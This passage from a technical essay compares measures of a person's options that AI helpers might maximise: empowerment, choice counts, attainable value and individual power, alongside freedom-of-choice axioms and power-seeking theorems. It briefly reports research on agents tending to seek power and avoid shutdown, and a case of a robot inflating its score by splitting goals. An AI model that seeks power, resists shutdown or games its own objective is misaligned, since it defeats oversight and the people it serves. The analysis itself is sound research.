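Here empowerment disagrees with the other measures. The agent misses its target less than a quarter of the time, but those misses remove nearly two thirds of the information. Attainable value falls only in proportion to the miss rate. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal would do better with three uncertain outcomes if only success and failure matter.

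Discrete and entropic choice give the right answer here by luck. They would still rank the three outcomes higher if the agent hit its target only half the time, even though attainable value would then be just 0.19. Individual power agrees with attainable value here if its exponent is 1, and with empowerment if its exponent is above about 1.5.

The two measures can't drift apart completely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high chance of success guarantees some empowerment, if people can react to events as they go. Suppose there are $N$ equally weighted goals, of which a person can attain only one at a time, and none is attained at the start. If the average chance of success is $c$, and $c$ is at least $1/N$, then

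$$\mathcal{E} \;\ge\; \log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $c$. The proof imagines an observer who guesses the person's goal from what happens. If people usually get what they aim for, the guess is usually right, so the outcome must carry information about the goal. That information can reach the outcome only through the person's actions.

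With eight goals, an average chance of 0.9 guarantees at least 2.25 bits of empowerment, and an average chance of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.60 bits. The guarantee can be quite loose, since empowerment in the free-choice case is actually 2 bits.

The converse isn't guaranteed, because a person may have a lot of control over things that are on nobody's list of goals. Even in the randomly generated sets, where every outcome was a goal, the rank correlation between empowerment and individual power averaged 0.58, meaning the two put a random pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time.

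### How far ahead to look

Some failures of the stand-ins are also failures of empowerment. The clearest failure observed with these scores came when Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper looked only a short way ahead and blocked a corridor. A recipient at the end of a corridor also has little empowerment over a short horizon, so in a deterministic grid, replacing the count with exact empowerment would probably have made no difference.

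Salge and colleagues note that with a one-step horizon, an agent in a locked room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field if the walls are more than a step away. Immediate choice has the same limit by definition.

Even empowerment may have no correct horizon. Ji and colleagues computed it in a grid of two rooms separated by a wall with a narrow opening. Over short horizons, empowerment was high both at the opening and in the middle of each room. Over longer horizons, it was highest at the opening, because an agent's next commitment there has the most effect on how quickly it can reach other places.

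For machines with momentum, physics can guide the choice of horizon. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) uses the time a vehicle needs to stop from top speed. If the horizon is much longer, every simulated path may end in a collision, and if it is much shorter, the paths have hardly begun to diverge. The equivalent for a person isn't obvious.

### What counts as a different outcome

Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent can sense the box, its empowerment is highest near the box, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in different places. If it can't sense the box, every cell has the same empowerment. Discrete and entropic choice depend in the same way on whether the designer includes the box in the state. In the extreme case where the state records every past action, each action sequence produces a different outcome, so all situations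 score the same, however confined the agent is.

Counting outcomes in too much detail can also reward useless control. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has three steps and four possible goals. One robot policy blocks the goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with them. The other freezes the switches and lets the person attain any goal. If every distinct path counts, empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and 3.7 bits with the goals. Counting only end states still gives 64 with the switches and 5 with the goals, so a helper trained on discrete choice would also wrongly prefer the switches. Attainable value is 0 with the switches and 1 with the goals.

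In continuous worlds, empowerment can depend heavily on how finely destinations are distinguished. If an agent can choose among 1,000 destinations within a millimetre of one another, and reach each exactly, it has about 10 bits of empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove that these bits can be almost useless, because all the destinations give nearly the same reward when reward changes only gradually with position.

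In a continuous deterministic world with infinitely many exact destinations, empowerment is infinite in every state. One remedy, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes, is to divide the outcomes into cells of a fixed size. Daubt and Redder instead drop $H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n)$, which entropic choice also leaves out, but still maximise over plans. The result is the logarithm of the volume that the agent can reach. As with Du and colleagues' variance score, dropping the term doesn't alter the ranking if noise is equally strong in every state, so it solves the problem in a deterministic world.

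One test multiplied a simulated drone's reward for approaching a target by an estimate of the reachable volume. Over 100 obstacle layouts, the drone succeeded 99% of the time with the most cautious setting, compared with 82% for an ordinary drone, but it took 7.6 seconds to clear the obstacle instead of 6.6. The drone was protecting its own options, and no helper has yet used this score to protect another agent's options.

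### Plans that react

The standard formula for empowerment assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in advance. Suppose a lift stops at one of two landings at random. Each landing has one button that opens the door to the garden and one that opens the door to the street, but the buttons' positions are swapped between landings. Someone who must choose a position before the lift arrives will end up in the garden half the time whichever they choose, so their empowerment over the end state is 0 bits. Someone who can see the landing before choosing can always get where they want, so their empowerment is 1 bit.

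Salge and colleagues expected reactive plans to require much more computation and make little difference in most situations. That may be true in an empty maze, but it seems doubtful for a helper, since people constantly adjust to what those around them do. Attainable value normally accounts for reactions, because a value function assumes the agent will see each new state before acting. Entropic choice reflects whatever the recipient does, whether or not it reacts.

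Reactions can also make effective empowerment exceed empowerment, which never happens with plans fixed in advance. A traveller boards a train that is equally likely to go to the mountains or the sea, hears the destination announced, and then takes out boots for the mountains or sandals for the sea. The choice of footwear reveals where the train will stop, so the traveller's actions and the end state share 1 bit of information. Effective empowerment calculated from this shared information is above 0, but empowerment is 0 because the traveller had no influence over the destination.

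Salge and colleagues warn that observed data is enough only if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Otherwise, someone has to intervene and see what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information, which adds up what the actions reveal about each new state beyond what earlier states had already revealed:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

After the announcement, the footwear adds nothing, so the total is 0, provided the state includes the announcement. A helper that hadn't heard it would still count the traveller as steering the train.

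### What each measure needs

| Measure | What the helper needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | Records of which states follow which | Impractical when there are too many states to list |
| Entropic choice | The same records, with frequencies | Needs many observations, especially in large state spaces |
| Immediate choice | The recipient's policy, or a network that predicts it | Training the network, then one calculation per state |
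| Spread of end states | A simulator and the recipient's possible actions | A few simulated runs per state |
| Effective empowerment | Records of the recipient's actions as well as its states | Estimating how well actions predict later states |
| Empowerment | The outcomes of every possible plan, usually from a simulator | Grows exponentially with the horizon, and needs a separate maximisation for each state |
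| Attainable value | A weighted set of goals and a model of how the recipient pursues them | One value function per goal |

A helper that can only watch is limited to discrete choice, entropic choice and immediate choice, plus effective empowerment if it can see actions. None of these measures counts something the recipient could do but never has. To count untried options, a designer has to supply either a model of the world or the recipient's actual policy, and the policy is enough only if it gives every action some probability.

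With a good model, attainable value can take much less computation than empowerment. For an agent with five actions looking ten steps ahead in a world with 90 states, finding the best chance of reaching each state from every other takes at most 90 × 90 × 5 × 10 = 405,000 action evaluations. Calculating exact empowerment in a noisy world requires considering nearly 10 million action sequences for each starting state.

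Designers can reduce that number by giving up exactness. Salge and colleagues describe a method that examines all short action sequences, keeps the few that add most to empowerment, and extends only those. If an agent with five actions keeps ten sequences after five steps, it examines about 34,000 sequences to look ten steps ahead. A little noise helps, because it favours sequences whose end states are far apart. But the method can miss a sequence that adds little to empowerment after five steps and leads to many more options only later, such as a walk to a distant key.

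## What should a measure of options count?

Discrete choice counts every state a recipient can reach, whether or not anyone would want to be there. Economists and philosophers debated this kind of score decades before anyone trained a helper on it. They ask how much freedom of choice a person gets from an option set, a list from which the person picks one option.

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) prove that the only ranking of option sets that satisfies their three axioms is the one in which a set with more options gives more freedom. They call this principle "naive", so the theorem is as much a reason to examine the axioms closely as an argument for counting options.

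### From three axioms to a count

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, states the axioms roughly as follows:

- All sets with a single option give the same amount of freedom.
- A set of two options gives more freedom than either of them alone.
- If two sets gain the same new option, or lose one that they share, their ranking doesn't change. Economists call this independence.

The axiom about single options ignores that one option may be far better than another. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, point out that this makes sense if the aim is to rank sets only by the freedom of choice they offer. A commuter who has to take the train has no more choice than one who has to walk.

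The axioms lead to a count, as the example of a commuter who might walk or use a train, a bus or a tram shows. Walking alone and the bus alone give equal freedom, so by independence, adding the train to both means {walk, train} gives as much freedom as {bus, train}. The train alone also gives as much freedom as the tram alone, so adding the bus to both means {bus, train} gives as much as {bus, tram}. Therefore {walk, train} and {bus, tram} give equal freedom, although they have no options in common. Swapping options one at a time like this shows that any two sets of the same size give equal freedom. Larger sets then give more freedom than smaller ones, because {walk, train} gives more than {walk}, and adding the same options to both preserves that ranking.

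Foster shows that the axiom about single options mostly determines the ranking. If an extra option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, the only ranking besides the plain count that fits the axioms treats all sets as equal. If independence also applies only to adding options and not to removing them, the rankings that fit are counts with a cap. With a cap of three, for example, thirty hospitals give no more freedom than three.

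In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals for two identical individuals. A large majority answered as if they ranked freedom by the number of options. Judgments of which menu was better overall varied much more between people, but rules based on the quality of the options fitted most people's answers.

The number of options still mattered to the overall judgement. In 48% of the cases where it was possible, participants preferred a menu that they thought gave more freedom even though its best hospital was no better, and more than 80% of participants did so at least once. A helper is meant to leave someone better off, so the overall judgements are probably more relevant to a designer, and they only partly support counting options.

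### Buses, poison and jobs nobody wants

Suppose a commuter can take a red bus, and the company adds a blue one that runs at the same time on the same route. The count rises from 1 to 2, but the commuter has hardly any more choice. The train alone and the red bus alone give equal freedom, so independence requires that they still give equal freedom when we add the blue bus to each. But most people would say that a train and a bus offer more choice than two buses. This is a counterexample to the half of independence that covers adding options, which Foster considers fundamental to the notion of freedom. Foster objects only to the half that covers removing them.

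Discrete choice avoids the simplest form of this problem because it ignores duplicate actions, but it still counts both buses if the state records the colour of the bus.

Counting options also gives credit for worthless ones. Adding poison to a café's menu of tea and coffee raises the count as much as adding juice. Gustafsson argues in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, a menu should have some of this value whenever rational people could disagree about which option is best. They could disagree about tea and juice, but presumably not about tea and poison.

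The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects more generally that nobody can judge how much freedom a set of options gives a person without considering what that person values and has reason to value. Three jobs that someone would hate give them less freedom than three they would love. If Sen is right, even the axiom about single options fails, because someone who can only take a job they love is freer, in the sense that matters, than someone who can only take one they hate.

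The philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring a person's overall freedom without regard to preferences. He argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning value that doesn't depend on which things someone is free to do. One reason is that people can't foresee which options they will need, so they have reason to want more options of any kind. Carter also proposes comparing actions by their extent in space and time instead of by their descriptions, so that describing one option as two doesn't increase measured freedom.

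The argument from ignorance suits a helper that knows nothing about the recipient's goal, but it is weaker when the helper has some information about it. For example, a helper that knows nobody wants poison has no reason to protect access to it.

### Weights, differences and changes of mind

The simplest repair is to give each option a weight and add up the weights, so that poison counts for almost nothing. But fixed weights don't solve the bus problem, because the blue bus is worth a lot to someone with no other transport and very little to someone who already has the red one.

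Diversity measures are based on how much the options differ. Klemisch-Ahlert's measure, which Foster mentions, uses the characteristics of the options instead of their number. A simple version would rank sets of departure times by their range. Trains at 8:00 and 8:01 have a range of one minute, and trains at 8:00 and 12:00 have a range of four hours. But adding a 10:00 train to the second pair wouldn't increase its range, even though many travellers would be glad of it.

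*The nature and measurement of freedom* (Suppes, 1996) proposes measuring freedom by the entropy of the proportions in which people choose the options. The popular vote in the 1860 US presidential election, which had four strong candidates, has 1.87 bits of entropy. The 1964 vote, when Lyndon Johnson easily beat Barry Goldwater, has 0.98 bits, the lowest in his table.

The economist Ken Binmore raised a version of the bus problem with Suppes, in which two candidates have the same politics. If each gets half the votes, the entropy is 1 bit, although voters had no real choice. Suppes answered by listing the yes-or-no properties that matter to voters and measuring the entropy over types of candidate. With $m$ properties there are $2^m$ possible types. Two candidates with the same properties belong to one type, so the entropy is 0. This also works for the buses, as long as colour isn't on the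 list.

Another objection is that a fair election can end 90% to 10%, which gives an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Suppes conceded that this objection has some force, but said he would be surprised if a free process led to a result that looks so unfree. His reply depends on many voters wanting different things, so it doesn't apply to a single recipient with a settled habit.

David Kreps, another economist, explained the value of extra options by uncertainty about future tastes. Kenneth Arrow later gave each possible taste a probability. If taste $k$ has probability $p_k$ and values option $x$ at $u_k(x)$, the value of a set $A$ is

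$$V(A) = \sum_k p_k \max_{x \in A} u_k(x)$$

Foster uses the example of Jill, a graduate who may want to teach or to be a civil engineer. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she will prefer teaching, and that her preferred job will be worth 10 to her and the other job will be worth 4. If she can only teach, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, but if she can choose between the two jobs, it is 10. A second, identical teaching post adds nothing, and neither does a job she would like less than the other two whatever her tastes.

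This is attainable value for someone who is certain to get whatever they pick. It handles both the buses and the poison, but assigns no value to choice itself. If Jill were sure to want to teach, the option of engineering would be worth nothing. If instead every job were equally likely to be the only one she wanted, the value would amount to a count of the jobs open to her, as it does with a uniform distribution over states.

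A stricter version doesn't use probabilities. It ranks one set at least as high as another only if, under every taste Jill might have, the best option in the first set is at least as good as the best option in the second. This is the non-obstruction condition applied to option sets, and it leaves many pairs unranked, such as teaching alone and engineering alone.

### Counting goals instead

Pattanaik and Xu assume that people always get the option they choose. Foster considers relaxing this assumption by letting each option belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. He conjectures that similar axioms would then lead to a sum in which each option contributes some increasing function of its degree.

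Individual power has this form, with goals in place of options. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham derive it from seven axioms. Let $C_g(s)$ be the probability that a person in state $s$ would attain goal $g$ if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The axioms are:

1. Only the probabilities matter, not which goal has which probability.
2. Power varies continuously with each probability and rises whenever one of them rises.
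3. If a goal is equally attainable in two states, it doesn't affect which state gives more power.
4. Adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
5. Shifting some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
6. Multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor, as a delay does, leaves the ranking of states unchanged.
7. If life consists of two unrelated parts and every goal combines one aim from each, the power in the two parts adds up.

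The first three are close relatives of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, and they make power an increasing function of a sum with one term $f(C_g)$ for each goal. Axiom 4 makes $f(0)$ zero, and axiom 5 makes the curve of $f$ bend upwards. The only such functions that satisfy axiom 6 are powers, $C_g^\zeta$ with an exponent $\zeta$ above 1, apart from a constant factor. Under axiom 7, combining the two parts of life multiplies their sums, and the logarithm is what turns a product into a sum. The result is

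$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain $k$ goals for certain, and no others, has $\log_2 k$ bits of individual power, so when nothing is left to chance, power depends only on the number of attainable goals. With four such goals at work and eight at home, there are 32 ways to pair a work goal with a home goal, which gives 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one goal. The current state then always contributes 1 to the sum, so power can't be negative. The examples below leave out this contribution, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do.

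### What the exponent does

Suppose Ann can pick either of two prizes. Ben can toss either of two fair coins, and each coin decides between a separate pair of prizes, so he can get any one of the four prizes with probability one half.

| Exponent | Ann: two certain goals | Ben: four goals at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit | −1 bit |

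With an exponent of 2, each of Ben's goals contributes 1/4, so the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0. He would need eight goals, each with probability 1/2, to match Ann. Ben's empowerment is 1 bit, the same as Ann's, because his choice of coin determines which pair his prize comes from.

Axiom 5 rules out an exponent of exactly 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, mainly because it makes the measure symmetric. With eight possible outcomes, a person who can bring about any of them has 3 bits, and a person who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0. If pure chance picks the outcome, an exponent of 2 gives the person −3 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it. The symmetry is neat, but it isn't evidence that people prefer a fixed outcome to one left to chance.

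Axiom 5 also has a drawback. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of attaining each of two goals, and a helper could change this to 70% and 30%. With an exponent of 2, the sum rises from 0.50 to 0.58, so the helper makes the change without knowing which goal the person has. If the person is equally likely to have either goal, their overall chance of success is still 50%. If they have the goal that became harder, they are worse off.

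The score can also fall when there are too many options, which is a more attractive consequence. Suppose someone is nine times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other one. If every option serves a different goal, the probability of achieving each goal is $9/(k+8)$ with $k$ options. With an exponent of 2, power is 0.70 bits for two options, peaks at 1.34 for eight and falls to 1.05 for twenty. With an exponent of 1, it would keep rising as options were added. Ferreira and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people valued a menu less than its best item, perhaps because they were afraid of making a mistake.

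### Who draws up the list of goals?

If the goal is to get to work, the second bus adds to individual power only if it makes arriving more likely or quicker. But if the list treats taking each bus as a separate goal, both buses count. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest making every possible state a goal, so that no separate list is needed.

In most environments, where different routes can lead to the same state, their simplified formula for this in effect treats every path from the current state as a goal. A commuter with one bus can stay at home, board the bus, or board it and ride to work, which makes three paths. The second bus, which differs only in colour, adds two more. Ignoring discounting, this raises power from $\log_2 3$ to $\log_2 5$, or from 1.58 to 2.32 bits.

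If every state must belong to some goal, the measure again counts worthless options, such as having drunk poison. A designer could reduce this problem by grouping all the outcomes that nobody wants into one broad goal, which would count only once, but the designer would have to judge which outcomes those are.

Sen's objection applies almost unchanged. Axiom 1 treats all goals alike, so three jobs that someone would hate give as much power as three they would love. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could replace the plain sum with an average over its current beliefs about the person's goals. This would partly answer Sen's objection, but it gives up axiom 1, and the robot would again have to infer the person's goals.

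Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of score can also game the choice of goals. For example, a robot that could edit the list of goals could split one that the person is already certain to attain into ten equally certain ones. If the original goal were the only one listed, the person's measured power would rise from 0 to 3.32 bits even though nothing in their life had changed.

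## Does having more options mean getting more of what one wants?

Axioms can determine which option set gives more freedom, but a helper trained on an option count is useful only if recipients with more options also get more of what they want. Several theorems support that link when goals vary widely and evenly. The support is much weaker when goals are unevenly distributed, and the theorems guarantee nothing about a particular person's goal.

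### When one future contains a copy of another

Franzmeyer and colleagues base their case for maximising another agent's choice on a theorem about agents acting for themselves. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied whether highly intelligent agents would tend to gain power and avoid shutdown. They proved that if the set of possible futures after one action contains a copy of the set after another, most reward functions favour the action with the larger set. Franzmeyer and colleagues reason that if open options serve so many goals, a helper that opens them for another agent will probably help, whatever that agent wants.

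Suppose an agent stands between two doors. Behind the left door is a library, and behind the right door are a kitchen and a garden. The agent stays permanently in whichever room it picks. If a reward function makes the library the best room, swapping the rewards of the library and the kitchen makes the right door better. Every reward function that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right, and no two share a partner, so at least as many reward functions favour the right door. In this example, more do. If the rewards are 5, 3 and 1, the best room is behind the right door in four of the six ways to assign them.

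"Most" has the same meaning in the theorem. If we list all the ways to rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger future as favour the smaller one. This holds without any assumption about which rewards are likely, but it is a count of rearrangements and doesn't describe what people want. For every reward function in which coffee is good and poison is bad, the list includes one in which poison is good and coffee is bad.

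The condition about copies requires that, for each way the agent could behave after going left, there is a way to behave after going right that visits matching states at the same times and with the same probabilities. It also requires that the agent have no other way to reach those states. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe this condition, but then conclude that an optimal agent will choose the action whose future contains more states, which doesn't follow.

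A small change to the example shows why. The right door now leads to ten passages, which all lead at the next step to one cellar, where the agent stays. The left door leads to two rooms, and the agent can stay in either. One step past the door, the agent has ten possible positions on the right and two on the left. But a patient agent cares mainly about where it ends up, and in two thirds of all rearrangements the best final location is one of the two rooms on the left. A longer look-ahead horizon corrects the count, as it did in the blocked corridor.

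### What a helper can take from the theorem

Turner and colleagues consider an agent choosing for itself, so applying their result to a helper requires further argument. If the helper opens a door and changes nothing else, the recipient can still do everything it could do before. If it acts optimally, it therefore gets at least as much reward as before under every reward function, and no theorem is needed to show this. The theorem is relevant when the helper has to trade some options for others, for example because it can hold only one of two doors open.

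A recipient that makes mistakes can end up worse off even when the helper only adds options. Suppose the recipient is Boltzmann-rational, as Franzmeyer and colleagues assume, so it usually but not always picks the better option. If its only option is worth 1 and the helper adds an option worth 0, the average value it gets falls from 1 to 0.73. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theory of power-seeking to a range of decision-makers, including ones that are far from optimal. Their work strengthens the case that agents will tend to pursue options, but it doesn't show that those options will benefit them.

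Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as, roughly, the average return it could get over a distribution of reward functions, leaving out the reward for its current state. This measure is close to attainable value and depends just as much on the distribution. If the only possible reward function rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

Their measure can also be used to test whether a helper should count options or take the logarithm of the count, a comparison that neither paper makes. Suppose the recipient can pick one of $k$ rooms to stay in. If each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of the $k$ rooms is worth $k/(k+1)$ on average. If instead only one of 16 rooms is worth 1, the rest are worth nothing, and each room is equally likely to be the valuable one, the average is $k/16$.

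| Rooms open | Bits | Each room has its own random reward | One of 16 rooms is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When every room has its own random reward, even the logarithm of the number of rooms overstates the benefit of having more. Each doubling adds one bit to the logarithm, but going from 8 rooms to 16 raises the average reward by only 0.05. When only one room matters, the benefit is proportional to the number of rooms.

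This affects a helper's choice between guaranteeing 8 reachable states and taking an even chance of 2 or 16. A helper trained on counts takes the gamble, while one trained on entropy takes the guarantee. With independent random rewards, the guarantee is worth 0.89 and the gamble 0.80, so entropy leads to the better choice. With a single valuable room, the guarantee is worth 0.50 and the gamble 0.56, so counting leads to the better choice. Counting therefore suits someone looking for one particular thing, and entropy is safer for someone who would be fairly happy with many outcomes.

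### A lower bound on average reward

Franzmeyer and colleagues concede that their measures come without strict guarantees about the recipient's reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has a theorem that provides one for effective empowerment, under some strong assumptions. Let $\mathcal{J}$ be the person's average reward over many possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ be the person's effective empowerment in nats, added up over time with discounting. Then

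$$\mathcal{J} \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$$

where $e$ is about 2.72 and $\beta$ measures how strongly the person favours better actions.

The theorem assumes that every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states is equally likely. It also assumes that the person can reach every state in the long run and that the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The proof has two main steps. First, over a very long horizon, where a person ends up depends on their goal and no longer on where they started or what they did first, so their actions can't carry more information about the distant future than about the goal. The second step sets a limit on how much actions can reveal about a goal. A person who doesn't care which action they take will pick at random and reveal nothing, so actions that reveal a goal are a sign that some actions are worth much more to the person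 than others. The person picks those more valuable actions more often, and so earns reward.

With $\beta = 5$, effective empowerment of 0.25 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 1 nat guarantees at least 0.54. A helper that raises effective empowerment from 0.25 to 1 nat therefore raises the guaranteed minimum, but the person's actual reward could still fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee also weakens as people get better at choosing. With $\beta = 50$, 1 nat guarantees only 0.05.

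The assumption about long horizons is more worrying than the one about rewards. If a person's starting point makes no difference in the end, nothing they do has permanent consequences. The assumption therefore excludes eating an apple or locking oneself out, the kinds of cases in which option scores have misled helpers. The theorem also doesn't specify how close to 1 the discount factor must be, so it is hard to tell whether the 0.9 used by the standard assistant in the grid experiments is close enough.

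The guarantee doesn't hold for entropic choice in noisy worlds. Entropic choice is effective empowerment plus the effects of chance, so it can be high even when effective empowerment, and therefore the guaranteed reward, is zero.

### Guarantees in finite worlds

Ji and colleagues prove a similar bound that doesn't need a long horizon. In their setting, an agent has a set of skills before it knows its goal. It then learns its reward function and picks the skill with the highest expected return. Each state's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $N$, where $N$ is the number of states. If $I$ is the information in nats that the choice of skill carries about the future state, the average return $J$ of the chosen skill satisfies

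$$J \;\ge\; \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

Each bit therefore guarantees a return of about 0.34. An agent that ignored the reward and picked a skill at random would average 0.

The extension from here to counts and entropies isn't in the paper, but it is short. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the information that the recipient's actions carry about its end state. If the reward depends only on that state, each bit of entropic choice is worth at least 0.34 to a recipient that can pick its actions once it knows its goal. The same is true of each bit in the logarithm of discrete choice. This is probably the best theoretical support for these easily computed scores.

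The guarantee is loose, though, and becomes looser as options are added. With two certain outcomes, the guaranteed average return is 0.34, while the actual average is 0.80. With 16, the guarantee is 1.37, while the actual average is about 7.1.

A loose guarantee can rank situations wrongly. Ji and colleagues return to their example in which one state offers two certain outcomes and another offers three uncertain ones. The two certain outcomes provide 1 bit of empowerment and an average return of 0.80, while the three uncertain ones provide 0.57 bits and a return of 0.95. Part of the difference in return arises because rewards have a variance of 2 in the world with two outcomes and 3 in the world with three. With a variance of 1 in both, the returns would be 0.56 and 0.55, and empowerment would rank the states correctly. But if the agent also hit its target 80% of the time instead of 77%,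 the three uncertain outcomes would return 0.59 and still provide only 0.66 bits, so empowerment would again rank the states wrongly.

A good reason to tie the variance to the number of states is that describing the same world in more detail then doesn't change the average return. Suppose an agent can choose between two rooms, and the designer starts to record whether the light in each room is on, which is a matter of chance. The number of states doubles, so discrete choice rises from 2 to 4 and entropic choice from 1 bit to 2, but the agent's return doesn't change and its empowerment stays at 1 bit. A designer who relies on the bound to justify these scores therefore has to leave out details that the agent can't control.

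### A thousand destinations in a small circle

The earlier example of 1,000 destinations within a millimetre showed that high empowerment can be almost useless in a continuous world. Ji and colleagues prove this with an agent that has $K$ skills. Each skill takes the agent in one step to a different point, where it stays, and all the points lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of some centre. The point where the agent ends up identifies the skill it used. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the skills carry $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits about the future state, because a share $1-\gamma$ of the discounted future is the starting state, which gives no information about the skill.

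The rewards are smooth, which here means that moving one unit of distance changes the reward by at most 1. Two points in the circle are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so the average returns of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$.

Suppose one panel has 1,024 buttons, each of which takes a person to a different spot within a circle of radius one centimetre. Another has two buttons, which lead to rooms ten metres apart. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward changes by at most 1 point per metre.

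| Panel | Information | Largest possible difference in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 spots in a small circle | 9 bits | 0.018 points |
| Two rooms ten metres apart | 0.9 bits | 9 points |

The small circle provides ten times as much information as the choice between rooms, even though which room is chosen can matter 500 times as much. Doubling the number of spots in the circle adds another 0.9 bits, but choosing among them is still worth at most 0.018 points. If every point in the circle had a button, there would be no limit to the information.

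The guarantee for finite worlds doesn't prevent this because it assumes that neighbouring states have independent rewards, whereas for most physical goals a centimetre makes little difference. If rewards were independent here, one spot in the circle could be much better than the next, and having 1,024 to choose from would be valuable.

Discrete and entropic choice fail in the same way, again by calculation rather than experiment. The counts are 1,024 for the circle and 2 for the two rooms, and the entropies of the destinations are 10 bits and 1 bit if a person presses the buttons equally often. The variance score that Du and colleagues used gets this case right, since the variance is at most 0.0001 square metres for the circle and 25 square metres for the two rooms. The crudest of the scores therefore handles smooth rewards better than empowerment here, though it has other problems when useful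 end points lie between distant ones.

### Lopsided rewards

Even in a finite world, the guarantee depends on rewards varying about equally in every direction the agent could influence. If they vary less in one direction, the guarantee shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance. When that variance is a hundredth of what it would be with evenly spread rewards, the guarantee per bit falls from 0.34 to 0.034.

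In the extreme case, having more options guarantees no benefit. Ji and colleagues prove that for any number of skills there is a distribution of rewards, with as much total variation as one likes, under which the choice of skill makes no difference. For example, suppose a person can enter any of a thousand rooms but cares only about the weather, which is the same in all of them. The person has nearly 10 bits of empowerment, but none of it helps them get what they want.

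Almost everyone surely cares far more about having food and avoiding pain than about which of two identical chairs they sit on. A helper that scores every state equally may therefore spend most of its effort on differences that nobody would notice. Using attainable value avoids this problem only to the extent that the designer knows which differences matter to people.

### What someone's path reveals about their goal

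Ruiz-Serra and colleagues look for a direct connection between having influence and attaining goals. They add a quantity called goal revelation, the amount that an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens:

$$I(G;\xi) = H(G) - H(G \mid \xi)$$

Here $G$ is the goal, which the observer doesn't know, and $\xi$ is the sequence of states that follows. Suppose a person is equally likely to want to be in any of four rooms. If they always get to the room they want, the path reveals the goal completely, which gives 2 bits of information. If every door is locked, the path reveals nothing about the goal.

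Goal revelation sits between individual power and empowerment in a chain of inequalities:

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}$$

$B$ is a lower bound that rises with individual power, at least when a person has a modest chance of success. $I(A \to \xi)$ is the directed information from the person's actions to the states, and $\mathcal{E}$ is empowerment when the person can react to events.

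The first two inequalities come from the earlier proof that a high chance of success guarantees some empowerment, because people who usually succeed reveal their goals and can do so only through their actions. With four goals and a 90% chance of success, the path must reveal at least 1.37 bits about the goal. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

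None of the inequalities holds in reverse. A person can have far more influence than they use, since someone with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits. If someone dithers between two routes to the same room, their actions carry information unrelated to their goal. A person's path can also reveal a goal that they never attain.

### Control over the wrong things

In the earlier example with seven irrelevant switches and four goals, empowerment is higher when the robot blocks the goals and lets the person flip the switches than when it does the reverse. Goal revelation ranks the two policies correctly, since it is 0 bits when the person has only the switches and 2 bits when the person has only the goals.

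The difference in empowerment grows with the number of steps. With $m$ switches, $N$ goals and $T$ steps, empowerment is $T\log_2(m+1)$ with the switches and $\log_2(NT+1)$ with the goals. With ten steps instead of three, the switches give 30 bits, compared with 5.4 for the goals. A helper that maximises empowerment would choose the switches whenever they outnumber the goals, and the person would never attain anything.

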